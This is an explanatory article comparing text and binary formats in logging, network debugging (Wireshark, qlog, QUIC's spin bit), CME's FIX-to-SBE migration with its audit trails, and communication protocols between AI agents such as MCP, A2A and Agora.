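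Red Hat employed the journal's designers, but its main product still uses text files for long-term log storage, according to Red Hat's *Troubleshooting problems by using log files*. Many of its customers send logs from thousands of machines to a central server, but the journal's designers chose not to support the standard syslog network protocol. A US defence security guide for the product, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *RHEL 10 must have the "rsyslog" package installed* (2026), requires rsyslog because it can encrypt logs and send them to another machine, and doesn't mention readability. Text logs have lasted in large organizations at least partly because so many other programs and devices already support syslog, much as JSON has lasted in public interfaces.

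### How much computing does text logging waste?

Martin Thompson, who developed a binary format for financial trading, objects to text logs because they use too much computing. "Text-based logging is an abomination," he told George Lawton in an interview for TheServerSide, a site for programmers. He believes typical business applications use a shocking share of their processor time and memory for protocols and encoding.

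A program that logs in text how long an operation took, such as 0.335 seconds, has to convert a binary number into decimal digits and copy the same words around it every time. A binary log could store the number directly, with a short code in place of the words. Thompson accepts that text is easier for developers who are new to binary formats, and suggests that they write simple command-line tools to display the data. He gives no measurements for logging, and the overhead of text must vary widely. A trading system that records every price change would benefit much more from a binary log than a mail server that writes a few lines per message.

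### Compressing text without losing any of it

CLP, short for Compressed Log Processor, takes most of the repetition out of text logs after programs have written them. Rodrigues, Luo and Yuan (2021), in *CLP*, demonstrate it on a line much like this one:

```
2020-01-02T03:04:05.006 INFO Task task_27 assigned to container: [NodeAddress:172.128.0.57, ContainerID:container_31], operation took 0.335 seconds
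```

The software that wrote it produces many lines with the same words but different values. CLP separates the words into a template and stores it once, here as number 4. It puts values that are likely to recur in a second dictionary, where `task_27` is number 8, the network address is 9 and `container_31` is 10. The time and the duration become ordinary binary numbers. The whole line is then:

| Part | Stored as |
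|---|---|
| time | 1577934245006, in milliseconds since the start of 1970 |
| template | 4 |
| task, address, container | 8, 9, 10 |
| duration | 0.335 as an eight-byte number |

Even at eight bytes each, the six numbers take 48 bytes instead of 147. CLP then groups the times, templates and values into separate columns and compresses each one. To restore the line, it looks up template 4 and puts the values back in their places.

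Ordinary compressors do worse because changing values interrupt the repeated text. Uber's *Reducing Logging Cost by Two Orders of Magnitude using CLP* explains that a general compressor would find four separate repeated fragments in a shorter version of this line, while CLP treats them as one template.

The usual 32-bit format for decimal numbers can't always restore the exact text. It returns 2.3456789 as 2.3456788 and drops the final zeros from 0.100. Uber's engineers therefore designed a 32-bit code that stores the digits as a whole number, along with the sign, the number of digits printed and the position of the decimal point. For 0.335, it records 335, four digits, and a point three places from the right. If a number doesn't fit, CLP keeps it as text in the dictionary.

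CLP can also search compressed logs without turning all of them back into text. Suppose an engineer searches for `Task * assigned to container*:172.128*`, where each asterisk stands for any characters. `172.128*` could be the start of a network address or a decimal number, and `container*` could belong to the template or to a value. CLP lists six interpretations, checks them against its dictionaries, and looks for the matching numbers in the compressed messages. It turns only the lines it finds back into text.

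The researchers compared CLP with gzip and with Splunk Enterprise and Elasticsearch, two widely used systems that index logs for searching:

| Tool | Average compression ratio | 1,000 GB of logs would take |
|---|---|---|
| CLP | 32.20 | 31 GB |
| gzip | 16.38 | 61 GB |
| Splunk Enterprise | 2.86 | 350 GB |
| Elasticsearch | 1.75 | 571 GB |

Rodrigues and colleagues reported that searches in CLP were 4.2 times as fast as in Splunk and 1.3 times as fast as in Elasticsearch, and that CLP took in new logs more than 13 times as fast as either. They work for YScope, which develops CLP, and chose the queries to exercise all parts of their own system. *Modernizing Logging at Uber with CLP (Part II)* (Rodrigues, Xin and Luo, 2024), a later account by CLP's developers and an Uber engineer, recommends CLP for logs that don't need almost immediate searching and doesn't present it as a replacement for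 indexed systems.

### Uber's logs

Uber runs more than 250,000 data-analysis jobs a day, which could produce 200 terabytes of logs on a busy day. It kept the logs for only three days, which cost $180,000 a year. Engineers wanted to keep them for a month, but that would have raised the cost to $1.8 million. The constant small writes were also wearing out the disks, so Uber had stopped recording routine messages, which no log format could then recover, and kept only warnings and errors.

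Uber then built the first stage of CLP into the software that writes the logs. Over 30 days, this stage reduced 5.38 petabytes of logs to 31.4 terabytes, a ratio that Uber gives as 169 to 1. The company resumed logging routine messages and kept all its logs for a month, for about $10,000 a year.

Ordinary compression could have achieved most of that saving, though without CLP's faster searching. According to Uber's figures, the first stage of CLP achieved a compression ratio only 5–8% better than Zstandard, a free general-purpose compressor, would have on the same text. The complete version achieved a ratio 2.16 times that of Zstandard in a test on some of the logs.

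CLP doesn't solve the computing problem Thompson complained about, either. The program still converts 0.335 into text, and CLP then has to parse that text to recover the number. Uber found that parsing was the slowest part of the process, but could accept this because many of the machines had processor time to spare.

Uber's developers rarely deal with the compressed format directly. Their existing tools needed only a small change to recognize it, and a newer viewer restores the text in the browser. Rodrigues, Xin and Luo call the ability to read the original files "an essential requirement". A search may find the error, but a developer usually has to read the lines before it to understand the cause.

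### Text for people and binary between machines

Many companies now write structured logs, in which each entry has named fields as well as a sentence. For harald's login, a program might write this line of JSON:

```
{"severity":"INFO","service":"logind","user":"harald","message":"User harald logged in"}
```

Uber uses structured logs mostly for monitoring and free-text logs for debugging. *μSlope* (Wang, Gibson and colleagues, 2024) extends CLP's approach to semi-structured logs.

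OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting logs and performance data, gives each log entry a time, a severity, a body and any number of named attributes. Programs usually send these entries to a collecting server in a binary format, Protocol Buffers, over gRPC or plain HTTP. The standard also defines a JSON version for HTTP, which is easier to inspect when debugging. A developer can therefore write a log message as text and later read it as text on a web page, even though it was sent as binary.

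These systems made storage and transport binary, but developers can still describe events in words. The journal stores the sentence "User harald logged in" in a field, CLP can rebuild it to the last character, and OpenTelemetry carries it in the body. Thompson's approach goes further, since a program could record just a code and some numbers. That would save more computing, but a reader years later would need the right list of codes to learn that 4711 was a process and 500 was harald.

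## How do people inspect binary messages?

A Linux administrator can read the journal with one command because the log and its reading tool are on the same machine. Messages sent between programs are harder to read. Someone who captures one on the network may need the encryption keys, the schema and the connection's earlier traffic as well as a decoder, and usually only the people who run the programs at either end can supply those first three.

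### Wireshark and the keys

Wireshark, the traffic viewer that came up in the HTTP/2 debate, is the usual tool for decoding captured messages. It includes thousands of dissectors, which turn binary traffic into a readable list of fields and values. Each dissector handles one layer and passes the remaining bytes to the next. If a server sent the Ada record over gRPC, Wireshark would decode the network addresses, then TCP, then the HTTP/2 frame, then gRPC's five-byte prefix (a compression flag and a length), and then the ten bytes of the record. Clicking a field highlights the bytes it came from, so a reader can check the decoding.

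Encryption stops this process just after TCP. To continue, Wireshark needs the connection's secret keys, which one of the two endpoints has to save. Firefox and Chrome save them if the user sets an environment variable called SSLKEYLOGFILE before starting the browser. For each connection, the browser writes the secrets to a file along with a random number that identifies the connection. The browser also sends this number unencrypted when the connection opens, so Wireshark can use it to find the right secrets and decrypt the captured packets.

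The user has to do this in advance. Browsers and servers now create new keys for each connection and discard them afterwards, so even the server's owner can't decrypt an old capture with the server's permanent private key. An Internet provider that carries the traffic never has the keys.

Even with the decryption keys, Wireshark needs an HTTP/2 connection's earlier headers to decode later ones, and it needs the .proto files to interpret any Protocol Buffers messages. With gRPC, it can use the method name in the request's path to find the right message type in those files.

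### Getting from bytes to JSON

Protocol Buffers defines a standard JSON form for its messages, so any program with the schema can convert between binary and JSON. The ten-byte Ada record becomes `{"id":150,"name":"Ada","active":true}`. Raw data becomes letters and digits, and numbered choices become names. 64-bit integers go in quotation marks because JavaScript can't exactly represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion.

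Converting a binary message to JSON can lose data without warning. Suppose a newer program adds Ada's email address as field 4, but the person inspecting the message has the old schema, which ends at field 3. The converter leaves out the address, and the JSON looks complete. A decoder with no schema would at least have shown that field 4 contained something.

A developer who doesn't have the schema can sometimes get it from the server. gRPC has an optional feature called server reflection, which works like this with the command-line tool grpcurl:

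1. The tool asks the server for a list of its services.
2. It asks for the description of one of them, and the server returns the schema in a compiled form that the tool already knows how to read.
3. The developer writes a request in JSON, such as `{"id":150}`.
4. The tool converts the request to binary, sends it, and prints the reply as JSON.

Reflection works only if the server's operators turn it on, and many leave it off on public servers because a full list of methods is useful to attackers too. It also returns only the current schema, which may not fit a message from last year. An auditor who relies on reflection gets the schema from the organization being audited.

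Another approach is for the server to accept JSON as well as binary. Twirp, from the video-streaming company Twitch, and Connect, from Buf, both generate server code from a .proto file that handles the two formats. A client chooses one in a header. This request to a Connect server uses JSON:

```
POST /people.Directory/GetPerson HTTP/1.1
Host: example.com
Content-Type: application/json
Content-Length: 10

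{"id":150}
```

The reply is the 37-byte JSON record. A program that needs speed sends the same request with `application/proto` in the header and gets the ten-byte version. So developers can again test a server by hand, much as they could with telnet and a mail server. This test is slightly less reliable than the old one, because JSON requests go through a different decoder from the binary traffic, so the test will succeed even if the binary decoder is faulty.

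| Remedy | What it needs | Who can't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Wireshark | keys from an endpoint, and often the start of the connection and the schema | observers between the endpoints, if the traffic is encrypted |
| Standard JSON form | the decrypted message and the right schema | outsiders without the .proto file |
| gRPC reflection | a server with reflection turned on | anyone the operator doesn't allow to connect |
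| Twirp or Connect | a server built with the framework | anyone who wants to read messages between other programs |

All of these work well for the developers of a service. An outsider can use them only if somebody at an endpoint cooperates.

### qlog

QUIC, the transport that HTTP/3 uses in place of TCP, hides more from observers than earlier encrypted connections did. TCP numbers the data it sends and acknowledges the data it receives. An observer without keys can read these numbers and acknowledgements even if the contents are encrypted, and a network operator can use them to work out how long packets take and how many go missing. QUIC encrypts its packet numbers and acknowledgements too. Saif and Matrawy (2025), in *Demystifying QUIC from the Specifications*, call it impossible to understand or debug the protocol from packets alone.

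The keys solve only part of the problem. *An Early Benchmark of Quality of Experience Between HTTP/2 and HTTP/3* (2020) points out that QUIC's internal state is hard to infer from its traffic. For example, a server may treat a packet as lost after waiting a certain time and then slow down. The slowdown is visible in the traffic, but the server doesn't transmit the reason for it.

Robin Marx and colleagues therefore proposed qlog, a common format in which the endpoints record what they do. It is based on JSON. A simplified entry might look like this:

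```
{"time":2412.5,"name":"quic:packet_lost",
 "data":{"header":{"packet_number":118},"trigger":"time_threshold"}}
```

This means that, 2,412.5 milliseconds into the recording, the program decided packet 118 was lost because the program had waited too long for an acknowledgement. Several widely used QUIC programs can write qlog files. qvis draws charts from these files, and pcap2qlog converts captured packets into qlog if the user has the decryption keys.

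A Wireshark trace shows what crossed the network, while a qlog file is written by the program itself and can include the reasons for what it did. But if the program has a fault, its log may be wrong too, and network operators can't see the log unless whoever runs the program gives it to them.

### The spin bit

QUIC's designers deliberately left network operators one signal, the spin bit. This unencrypted bit, carried in most packets, lets an observer measure the round-trip time between client and server.

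The client starts by sending packets with the bit set to 0. The server copies the bit from the latest packet it has received into the packets it sends. The client then switches to the opposite of whatever value comes back, so the bit flips once per round trip. An operator in the middle who sees it flip every 60 milliseconds can tell that the round trip takes about 60 milliseconds, but learns nothing else from the bit.

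The spin bit works only if both endpoints use it, and either can refuse. Endpoints that do use it must still turn it off on at least one connection in 16. This keeps connections without it common, so that networks don't start treating them as suspicious.

Kunze, Sander and Wehrle (2023), in *Does It Spin?*, measured how many websites use QUIC's spin bit. They took about 219 million domain names from lists of popular sites and official registries, requested each home page over HTTP/3, and recorded the connections in qlog. About 10% of the domains that supported QUIC used the spin bit, but only 6.9% of those from the lists of popular sites did.

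| Company | QUIC connections in the test | Share using the spin bit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 11.48 million | 0% |
| Google | 6.16 million | 0.1% |
| Hostinger | 1.55 million | 51.9% |
| Fastly | 0.33 million | 0% |
| OVH | 0.22 million | 60.4% |

These figures cover domain names ending in .com, .net and .org. Cloudflare and Google together accounted for more than three quarters of the connections, so their decisions largely determined the result. Most of the support came from smaller hosting companies, and over 80% of the connections that used the bit went to a single web server program, LiteSpeed. Much of the adoption may therefore have come from one developer's decision to include the feature.

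The spin bit's measurements were also often inaccurate. Kunze and colleagues compared them with the more precise estimates that the client program made from acknowledgements. The two were within 25% of each other on 30.5% of connections that used the bit, but on 51.7% the spin bit overestimated the round-trip time more than threefold. This is probably because the bit can't flip until the server sends something, so the measurement includes the time the server spends preparing the page. The test used short visits, where this delay matters most, so measurements should be more accurate on longer connections.

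About 11% of the connections in the table's sample used the spin bit. If a third of those gave a good estimate, an operator could measure the delay accurately on fewer than 4% of connections.

Kunze and colleagues suggest that support is low because the feature brings no immediate benefit to those who would have to implement it. Privacy is a weak explanation, because earlier research had found that the round-trip time reveals very little about a user's location. Network operators would benefit from the feature, but they can't add the bit themselves. Visibility is likely to remain patchy when it depends on one group doing optional work for another, even if that work is only adding one bit.

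Recent papers don't suggest that this has changed much. *Measuring Round-Trip Response Latencies Under Asymmetric Routing* (2025) notes that deployment "may be limited" and describes continuous measurement of response times by passive observers as an unsolved problem. In *PEMI*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the spin bit only as a supplementary signal. Their system sits between the endpoints and guesses which packets are missing by matching bursts of packets in one direction with replies in the other. It then resends the missing packets, which made file transfers up to 2.5 times as fast in tests on unreliable links. A device can therefore do useful work without reading the messages, but PEMI has to use a complicated method to estimate information that TCP headers show openly.

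But QUIC's designers had a good reason to hide those headers. Zhang and colleagues cite studies that found devices interfering with TCP on at least a quarter of Internet paths, for instance by splitting one connection into two. Such devices are built for TCP headers in a particular format, so engineers can now hardly change TCP without breaking connections. Readable fields are useful to outsiders, but the more outsiders rely on them, the harder the protocol is to change.

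### From text orders to binary ones

CME Group, which runs four large US futures exchanges, didn't leave visibility to its customers' goodwill. Trading firms send it orders through an interface called iLink. Version 2 used the text format of FIX, a standard that US stockbrokers created in the 1990s. In that format, an order to buy five contracts at a price of 27,480 would include fields like these:

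```
35=D|11=U042|54=1|38=5|40=2|44=27480
```

The number before each equals sign identifies the field, so 44 is the price, 38 the quantity and 54 the side, where 1 means buy. The separator is an unprintable control character, which tools usually show as a vertical bar. Any editor can open such a message, but to understand it, a person has to know the field numbers or look them up in the FIX manual.

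FIX's text format became too slow for firms that measure delays in microseconds, according to the FIX Trading Community, which maintains the standard. As with JSON, a computer has to convert numbers to and from text. It also has to look for each field, because many fields are optional and they can come in almost any order. The group says some applications spent up to 80% of their processor time on conversion, but doesn't say which applications or how the figure was measured.

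Version 3 of iLink uses Simple Binary Encoding, or SBE, which the same group designed. A sample order in CME Group's *Mandatory Migration* (2023) is 144 bytes long and begins like this:

| Position | Bytes | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 90 00 | 144 bytes in total |
| 3–4 | FE CA | CME's version of SBE |
| 5–6 | 84 00 | 132 bytes of fields follow the headers |
| 7–8 | 02 02 | template 514, a new order |
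| 9–12 | 08 00 08 00 | schema 8, version 8 |
| 13–20 | 00 70 A3 2F FE 18 00 00 | price |
| 21–24 | 05 00 00 00 | quantity: 5 |
| 25–28 | 88 A0 00 00 | contract number 41096 |
| 29 | 01 | buy |
| 30–33 | 04 00 00 00 | message number 4 |
| 34–53 | 41 42 43, then 17 zeros | sender: ABC |

Numbers are stored with the lowest byte first, and each byte is worth 256 times as much as the one before. In decimal, the price bytes are 0, 112, 163, 47, 254, 24, 0 and 0, so the sum is:

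112 × 256 + 163 × 256² + 47 × 256³ + 254 × 256⁴ + 24 × 256⁵ = 27,480,000,000,000

The schema specifies nine decimal places for prices, so this price is 27,480. The message doesn't show where the decimal point belongs, so reading it with the wrong schema could give the wrong price, just as it gave Ada the wrong id.

According to CME Group's *iLink Simple Binary Encoding*, the message contains only data, without tags or separators, so a program finds each field by its position. In every new order the price is in bytes 13 to 20, and the processor can load it directly. In text FIX, the program first has to find tag 44, which marks the price, and a Protocol Buffers decoder has to go through the earlier fields. The fixed layout also helps the processor fetch the right memory in advance, and it suits the specialized chips that some trading firms use instead of software.

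The drawback is wasted space. The sender's name has three letters but takes 20 bytes, and so does the four-character order number. The order has no stop price, a price that would trigger it later, yet the message uses eight bytes to show that the price is missing. The minimum quantity, displayed quantity and expiry date are also missing, and the padding and empty fields together take up 51 of the 144 bytes. Protocol Buffers would leave out almost all of those 51 bytes. Compression could shrink them too, but it would take time, which these firms want to save.

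### How CME moved its customers

At first CME kept the text format for firms that didn't need the extra speed. OnixS (2020), which sells trading software, reported that the binary interface was fully live on CME's fast connections on July 26, 2020, and that slower firms could still send text through a separate "convenience gateway". CME later decided to convert that gateway too, and ran both formats there from January 2024. CME Group (2024) set March 1, 2025 as the final deadline for moving to binary, after which each remaining text session would cost $1,000 a week until CME shut the text version on April 6. CME Group's *CME Globex Notices* (2025) repeated the closing date a few days before.

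Like the companies that kept JSON for their public interfaces, CME couldn't update its customers' programs, but firms that wanted to trade futures on its exchanges had to follow its rules. OnixS (2025) described the change as a rewrite for programs that connect directly to the exchange, because both the encoding and the procedure for opening and maintaining a session had changed. OnixS sells software that does this work, so it had reason to stress the difficulty, but the two interfaces were incompatible.

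### The audit trail

CME requires every firm to keep a record of its orders, which CME can use to investigate suspicious trading. According to OnixS, firms had produced this record from the text logs of their iLink 2 software, but this method was "no longer possible" with binary messages. CME's rules require firms to decode the binary messages and write a readable record from them.

CME Group's *Order Routing/Front-End Audit Trail Requirements* (2020) restates the rules for the move to iLink 3. They require a record of every message that a firm's system sends to or receives from the exchange. Times must be accurate to at least a millisecond, and the person who enters an order must not be able to change them. The clearing firm that guarantees the connection is responsible for keeping the record for at least five years and producing it on request. CME can supply copies of its own messages to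 a firm, but these aren't enough because they don't show what happened inside the firm's system.

CME had required a readable record well before the change. CME Group's *CME Globex Front-End Audit Trail Requirements*, as filed with the US futures regulator in 2015, lists 46 columns for a spreadsheet-style text file. Two columns contain identifiers that never appeared in the text messages. One links a client's order to the messages the firm then sent to the exchange, and the other links everything that later happened to the same order. An investigator could therefore follow an order more easily in the record than in the original text messages.

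The current version of CME Group's *CME Globex Front-End Audit Trail Requirements* allows firms to submit either such a file or FIX messages in the old text format, which writes each field as a tag, an equals sign and a value. CME does not accept binary files or XML. The text format is no longer sent over the connection, but it is still used to show binary messages to people, and Jeffries expects the same to happen to HTTP/1.1.

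Before trading, a firm must certify both its order system and its audit trail. It sends test orders in a practice environment and uploads the resulting record to a CME website, which checks each kind of message the firm plans to use. According to CME Group's *Audit Trail for iLink CSV*, a firm that fails one test must retake them all. Firms that had certified their audit trail for text orders had to recertify it for binary ones.

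Once the system is live, CME Group also asks for a complete, readable record of one trading day within ten days, according to its *Completing Certification*. Firms that were moving from the text version had six months instead, according to *CME Globex Front End Audit Trail iLink 3 Migration Requirements*. If a software vendor creates the records for all its customers, one customer's file is enough. If the customers run the software and store the records themselves, each one has to submit a file, because each could affect the accuracy of its file. CME also reviews audit trails every year.

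The readable record is especially useful when the schema changes. In early 2026 CME introduced version 9 of its schema, which added fields to several messages. CME Group's *iLink SBE Schema Update* (2025) warned firms with version 8 decoders to use the length in each message's header to skip the added fields correctly. CME Group (2026) then set May 8 as the last day for sending version 8 messages. Every message includes its schema version number, so an investigator in 2031 could identify the schema for an old binary file, but wouldn't have to find that schema to read the required text record.

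So CME's investigators kept their access, and the firms took on the extra work. A developer who used to open the log in an editor now needs a decoder and the schema, and has to maintain the software that writes the readable version. Free decoders exist, and CME publishes the schema to its customers as a readable XML file, so the inconvenience is probably modest after the initial rewrite. Neither CME nor OnixS gives figures on whether faults now take longer to find.

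The readable record is a translation, and a faulty converter could put the wrong price in every row. CME can detect such errors in messages that reached the exchange by comparing the firm's record with its own. It has no independent record of what happened inside the firm, such as when a client's order arrived, so it relies on the firm's software and clock for those events, as it did when orders were text.

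## What do AI agents send each other, and what does it cost?

CME can require a readable record of every order because orders have fixed fields, which a program with the schema can translate exactly. AI agents mostly send each other sentences. A binary format can shorten the formatting around a sentence but barely shortens the sentence itself, and most of the cost comes from having a language model write and read the sentence.

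### KQML and FIPA ACL

Programmers were designing languages for software agents long before language models existed. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a US defence research programme in the early 1990s. A question in KQML might look like this:

```
(ask-one :sender ada :receiver weather
  :language prolog :ontology forecasts
  :content "rain(springfield, friday, X)")
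```

The first word, called the performative, gives the kind of message, such as a question or a statement. The content is written in a separate language, here the logic language Prolog. The ontology defines the terms, and both agents need to share it to agree on what counts as rain.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) was an industry body founded in 1996, with members such as IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Sun. Its Agent Communication Language, FIPA ACL, defined 22 kinds of message in terms of the agents' beliefs and intentions. For example, an agent that sent "inform" was supposed to believe the content and to want the receiver to believe it. *LAP* (2026), a proposal for connecting agents to laboratory instruments, says these definitions proved impractical to implement and verify. A receiver sees only the message, which doesn't show what the sender's program believes.

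FIPA kept the meaning of a message separate from its encoding and specified three encodings: text, XML and a binary one that it called "bit-efficient". In the text version, a request from an agent called ada could begin `(request :sender (agent-identifier :name ada)`, which takes 45 bytes. With the codes in FIPA (2001), the same beginning takes 11:

| Bytes | Reading |
|---|---|
| fa | bit-efficient message, no code table |
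| 10 | version 1.0 |
| 13 | request |
| 02 | the sender follows |
| 02 | start of an agent identifier |
| 10 61 64 61 00 | the word "ada" |
| 01 | end of the identifier |

Two agents could also agree to keep a table of words they had already sent and replace each repeated word with a code of one or two bytes. HPACK later did much the same for HTTP/2 headers, and both methods have the drawback that nobody can decode a later message without the earlier ones. FIPA applied its compact codes only to the envelope, meaning the sender, the receiver and the other fields a program needs to handle the message, and left the content unchanged.

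In *Efficient Agent Communication in Wireless Environments*, Helin and Laukkanen tested the encodings for use over slow mobile connections. One test case took 175 bytes in the bit-efficient binary encoding, 351 in text and 638 in XML. Their laptop parsed the binary version in 16 milliseconds and the text in 25. At 9,600 bits a second, the slowest speed they tried, the binary version saved about 0.15 seconds over text. Opening a new connection took 0.6 seconds on the links with the longest delay, so reusing a connection saved more time than changing the encoding. They also warned that a compact envelope doesn't help much if the content is wordy.

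None of this gave agents a common language outside the laboratory. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) reports that FIPA ACL was used mainly in academic and defence projects, and attributes this to the difficulty of managing ontologies and the length of XML. Ontologies are the more convincing reason, because every pair of organizations had to agree on definitions before their agents could exchange anything useful. The length of XML is a weak explanation, because FIPA also offered two shorter encodings of the same messages. FIPA dissolved in 2005 and an IEEE committee took over its standards. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) calls the effort a failed attempt at standardization.

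### What agents send now

Language models let agents leave out the ontology, because a model can usually interpret a sentence without one. Two protocols now cover much of the rest. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 and handed to the Linux Foundation that June, connects agents to one another. *LAP* reports that production systems routinely combine them, with A2A passing a task to a suitable agent and MCP giving that agent its tools.

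MCP uses JSON-RPC, a convention for calling a function on another machine by sending its name and arguments as JSON. An agent that wants to search for flights might send this:

```
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"find_flights",
  "arguments":{"to":"Springfield","date":"2026-12-11"},
  "_meta":{"io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion":"2026-07-28"}}}
```

The Model Context Protocol specification requires UTF-8, so an MCP message is always text, even when developers write their own software to carry it. Until July 2026, a session began with the client and server exchanging the version and features they supported, and later messages relied on that exchange. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of both the opening exchange and the session. Every request now carries its version and the sender's capabilities (which the example leaves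 out), and a server that needs to keep information between requests gives the client an identifier to send back. The messages are longer, but someone who captures a single message no longer needs the start of the connection to interpret it. HTTP/2 made the opposite tradeoff by adopting HPACK, which shortens headers but can make them depend on earlier ones in the same connection.

A2A offers a choice of formats. Its specification defines the same operations for JSON-RPC, for ordinary web requests with JSON, and for gRPC, which sends them as Protocol Buffers. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a JSON file that describes what it can do and which formats it accepts. In JSON-RPC, a request could look like this:

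```
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":1,"method":"SendMessage","params":
{"message":{"messageId":"m1","role":"ROLE_USER","parts":
[{"text":"Book a flight to Springfield for Friday morning"}]}}}
```

Without the line breaks, this message takes 175 bytes. In Protocol Buffers it takes about 60. The sentence takes up 47 bytes in both formats. The receiving program extracts the sentence and turns it into tokens before a language model reads the request, so the model gets the same input either way.

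*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* classifies nine protocols and reports that all those connecting agents to one another allow structured fields and free text in the same message. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 18 protocols and finds that most handle delivery and format well but have few ways to check that both sides understand a message in the same way. Its example is a request to book a flight to Springfield, a name shared by cities in Illinois and Massachusetts. MCP and A2A can confirm that the request is valid JSON, but neither requires the receiving agent to ask which Springfield is meant.

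FIPA's ontologies would have dealt with that problem by giving each city its own term, though somebody would have had to write and maintain the list. Today's agents can communicate without a list, but *Contemporary Agent Technology* points out that the same prompt may produce different responses. Being able to read a message therefore doesn't mean anyone can predict what the receiver will do with it, much as reading an HTTP request didn't show how two servers would treat a misplaced space.

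### Why tokens cost more than bytes

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through the whole model. At 100 tokens a second, a 500-token message takes 5 seconds to write. The text is about 2 kilobytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second link sends in 16 microseconds. A binary format that halved the message's size would save 8 microseconds. Leaving out one unnecessary token would save 10 milliseconds, over a thousand times as much.

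Reading is faster than writing because a model can process many input tokens at once, and companies that sell access to models usually charge less for input than for output. But agents often read the same text repeatedly. Suppose five agents work in turn, and each one reads everything written so far and adds 500 tokens. Together they write 2,500 tokens and read 5,000. Ten agents would write 5,000 and read 22,500. Developers can reduce the repeated processing by storing the results of earlier reading, but the conversation still takes up space in each model's context, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

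In *The Cost of a Hop*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) timed a chain of three agents that takes a transcribed question, uses a language model to choose suitable Reddit communities, and searches them. They ran it with A2A and with NLIP, the Natural Language Interaction Protocol from the standards body Ecma International, which also sends JSON. Creating a message took at most about a quarter of a millisecond on average. The step that used the language model took 778 milliseconds with NLIP and 859 with the official A2A library. Even if a binary format had reduced the time to create a message to zero, it would have saved less than a thousandth of the time taken by the language model step.

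The protocols differed much more when no language model was involved. On one machine, passing the chosen communities to the search agent took about 7 milliseconds with NLIP and 69 with the official A2A library. Setting up the connection took 63 of those 69, probably because the library created a new web client and fetched the other agent's card each time. Another A2A library took 31 milliseconds in total. When Sinha and colleagues made the official library reuse its connections, setup fell below a millisecond, but sending became slower for reasons they couldn't explain, and the total fell only to 20 milliseconds. On a newer machine, the same change brought A2A close to NLIP.

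So two protocols that both use JSON differed nearly tenfold. Helin and Laukkanen found the same thing on their mobile links, and Wang and colleagues found that most of SPDY's effect came from how it used connections. The tests in *The Cost of a Hop* used a single chain and one request at a time, so they don't show how either protocol performs under heavy traffic.

The comparison between tokens and bytes also explains how a much larger message can save time. A model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes each, produces 8 kilobytes for every token:

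| 500 tokens sent as | Size | Time on a 1-gigabit link | Time on a 10-megabit link |
|---|---|---|---|
| text | 2 kilobytes | 16 microseconds | 1.6 milliseconds |
| hidden states | 4.1 megabytes | 33 milliseconds | 3.3 seconds |

The hidden states are about 2,000 times as large as the text, but a fast link can send them in less than 0.05 seconds, while writing the text takes 5 seconds. Most of that speed advantage disappears on a slow home connection.

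Sending hidden states instead of text saves much work only if the states already exist. When an agent reads a long document, its model computes hidden states for every token, and passing those on could spare the agent from writing a summary. But for a message the agent hasn't written yet, the model must produce the states through the same slow, sequential steps it would use to write the words, so sending the states would save almost nothing. The receiving model must also be able to use the states, and a different model generally can't without extra training or a converter.

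### Agora: talk first, then write a program

If most of the cost comes from the model, one remedy is to avoid using it for routine messages. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) describes Agora, a system that does this. Its agents use natural language for unusual requests and work out a fixed format for frequent ones.

In their first demonstration, one agent manages guided tours in London and another provides weather forecasts. It works like this:

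1. The tour agent asks for a forecast in a sentence, and the weather agent's model reads it, looks up the data and writes a sentence back.
2. After several such exchanges, the two models negotiate a format. The request will have a location and a date. The reply will have a temperature in degrees Celsius, rainfall in millimetres, and one of four words for the weather.
3. They write this down as a protocol document, a plain-text description of the format.
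4. Each model writes a short program, called a routine, that handles its side.
5. From then on, the tour agent sends messages such as `{"location":"London","date":"2024-09-27"}`, and neither side uses its model unless something goes wrong.

Negotiating the format and writing the routines cost 4.3 cents in model use. Each exchange in natural language cost 2 cents, so the work had paid for itself by the third forecast.

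A second demonstration had 100 agents, with 85 acting as assistants and 15 providing services such as taxis, hotels and restaurants. Handling 1,000 requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with natural language alone. The gap widened as agents shared their protocol documents and more of them switched to routines. But the test suited Agora well. The requests reached the assistants as JSON, the answers had to fit a set format, and only 15 agents offered services, so similar requests kept coming up. Agents that mostly handle new problems would have less use for routines.

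Agora's messages are also easier to inspect than most compact formats. They are still JSON with named fields, and each one includes a hash of its protocol document and a list of places to download it. Decoding a Protocol Buffers message with the wrong schema could turn an id of 150 into 75 without an error. An Agora receiver can use the hash to check that it has exactly the document the sender meant, and so can an auditor, as long as somebody has kept a copy. But Agora adds a new difficulty, because language models write both the document and the routines without a person checking them. An auditor who understands every message may still have to read the code to find out what the agents did with it.

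### Compressing the text

When agents do need their models, developers can try to make the messages shorter. Benzing (2026), in *Agent Context Compression Protocol (ACCP)*, proposes a compact notation that he says uses 60–90% fewer tokens than natural language or standard JSON. The document is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expired in October 2026. One of its examples reports an error:

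```
@data_agent>fail:fetch{src:api.crm|err:timeout_30s|retry:3|
  esc:@supervisor}
```

This seems to mean that an agent's request for data from a customer database timed out after 30 seconds, and that the agent is referring the problem to a supervisor. It isn't clear whether the agent has already retried three times or whether someone else should.

Benzing counts 18 tokens for a message of this kind and 60 for the same message in natural language. Both numbers look doubtful. The example has 75 characters, so 18 tokens would mean more than four characters per token. That is about right for ordinary English prose, but models usually split symbols and abbreviations into smaller pieces, so 25 to 30 tokens seems more likely. The draft also requires every message to include an identifier, a sequence number and a time, which the example omits and which add at least 38 characters. A brief English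 sentence can convey the same error in about 23 tokens and leave no doubt about the retries: "The customer database timed out after 30 seconds and three retries, so I'm passing this to the supervisor." Much of the claimed saving may come from comparing a terse code with wordy English.

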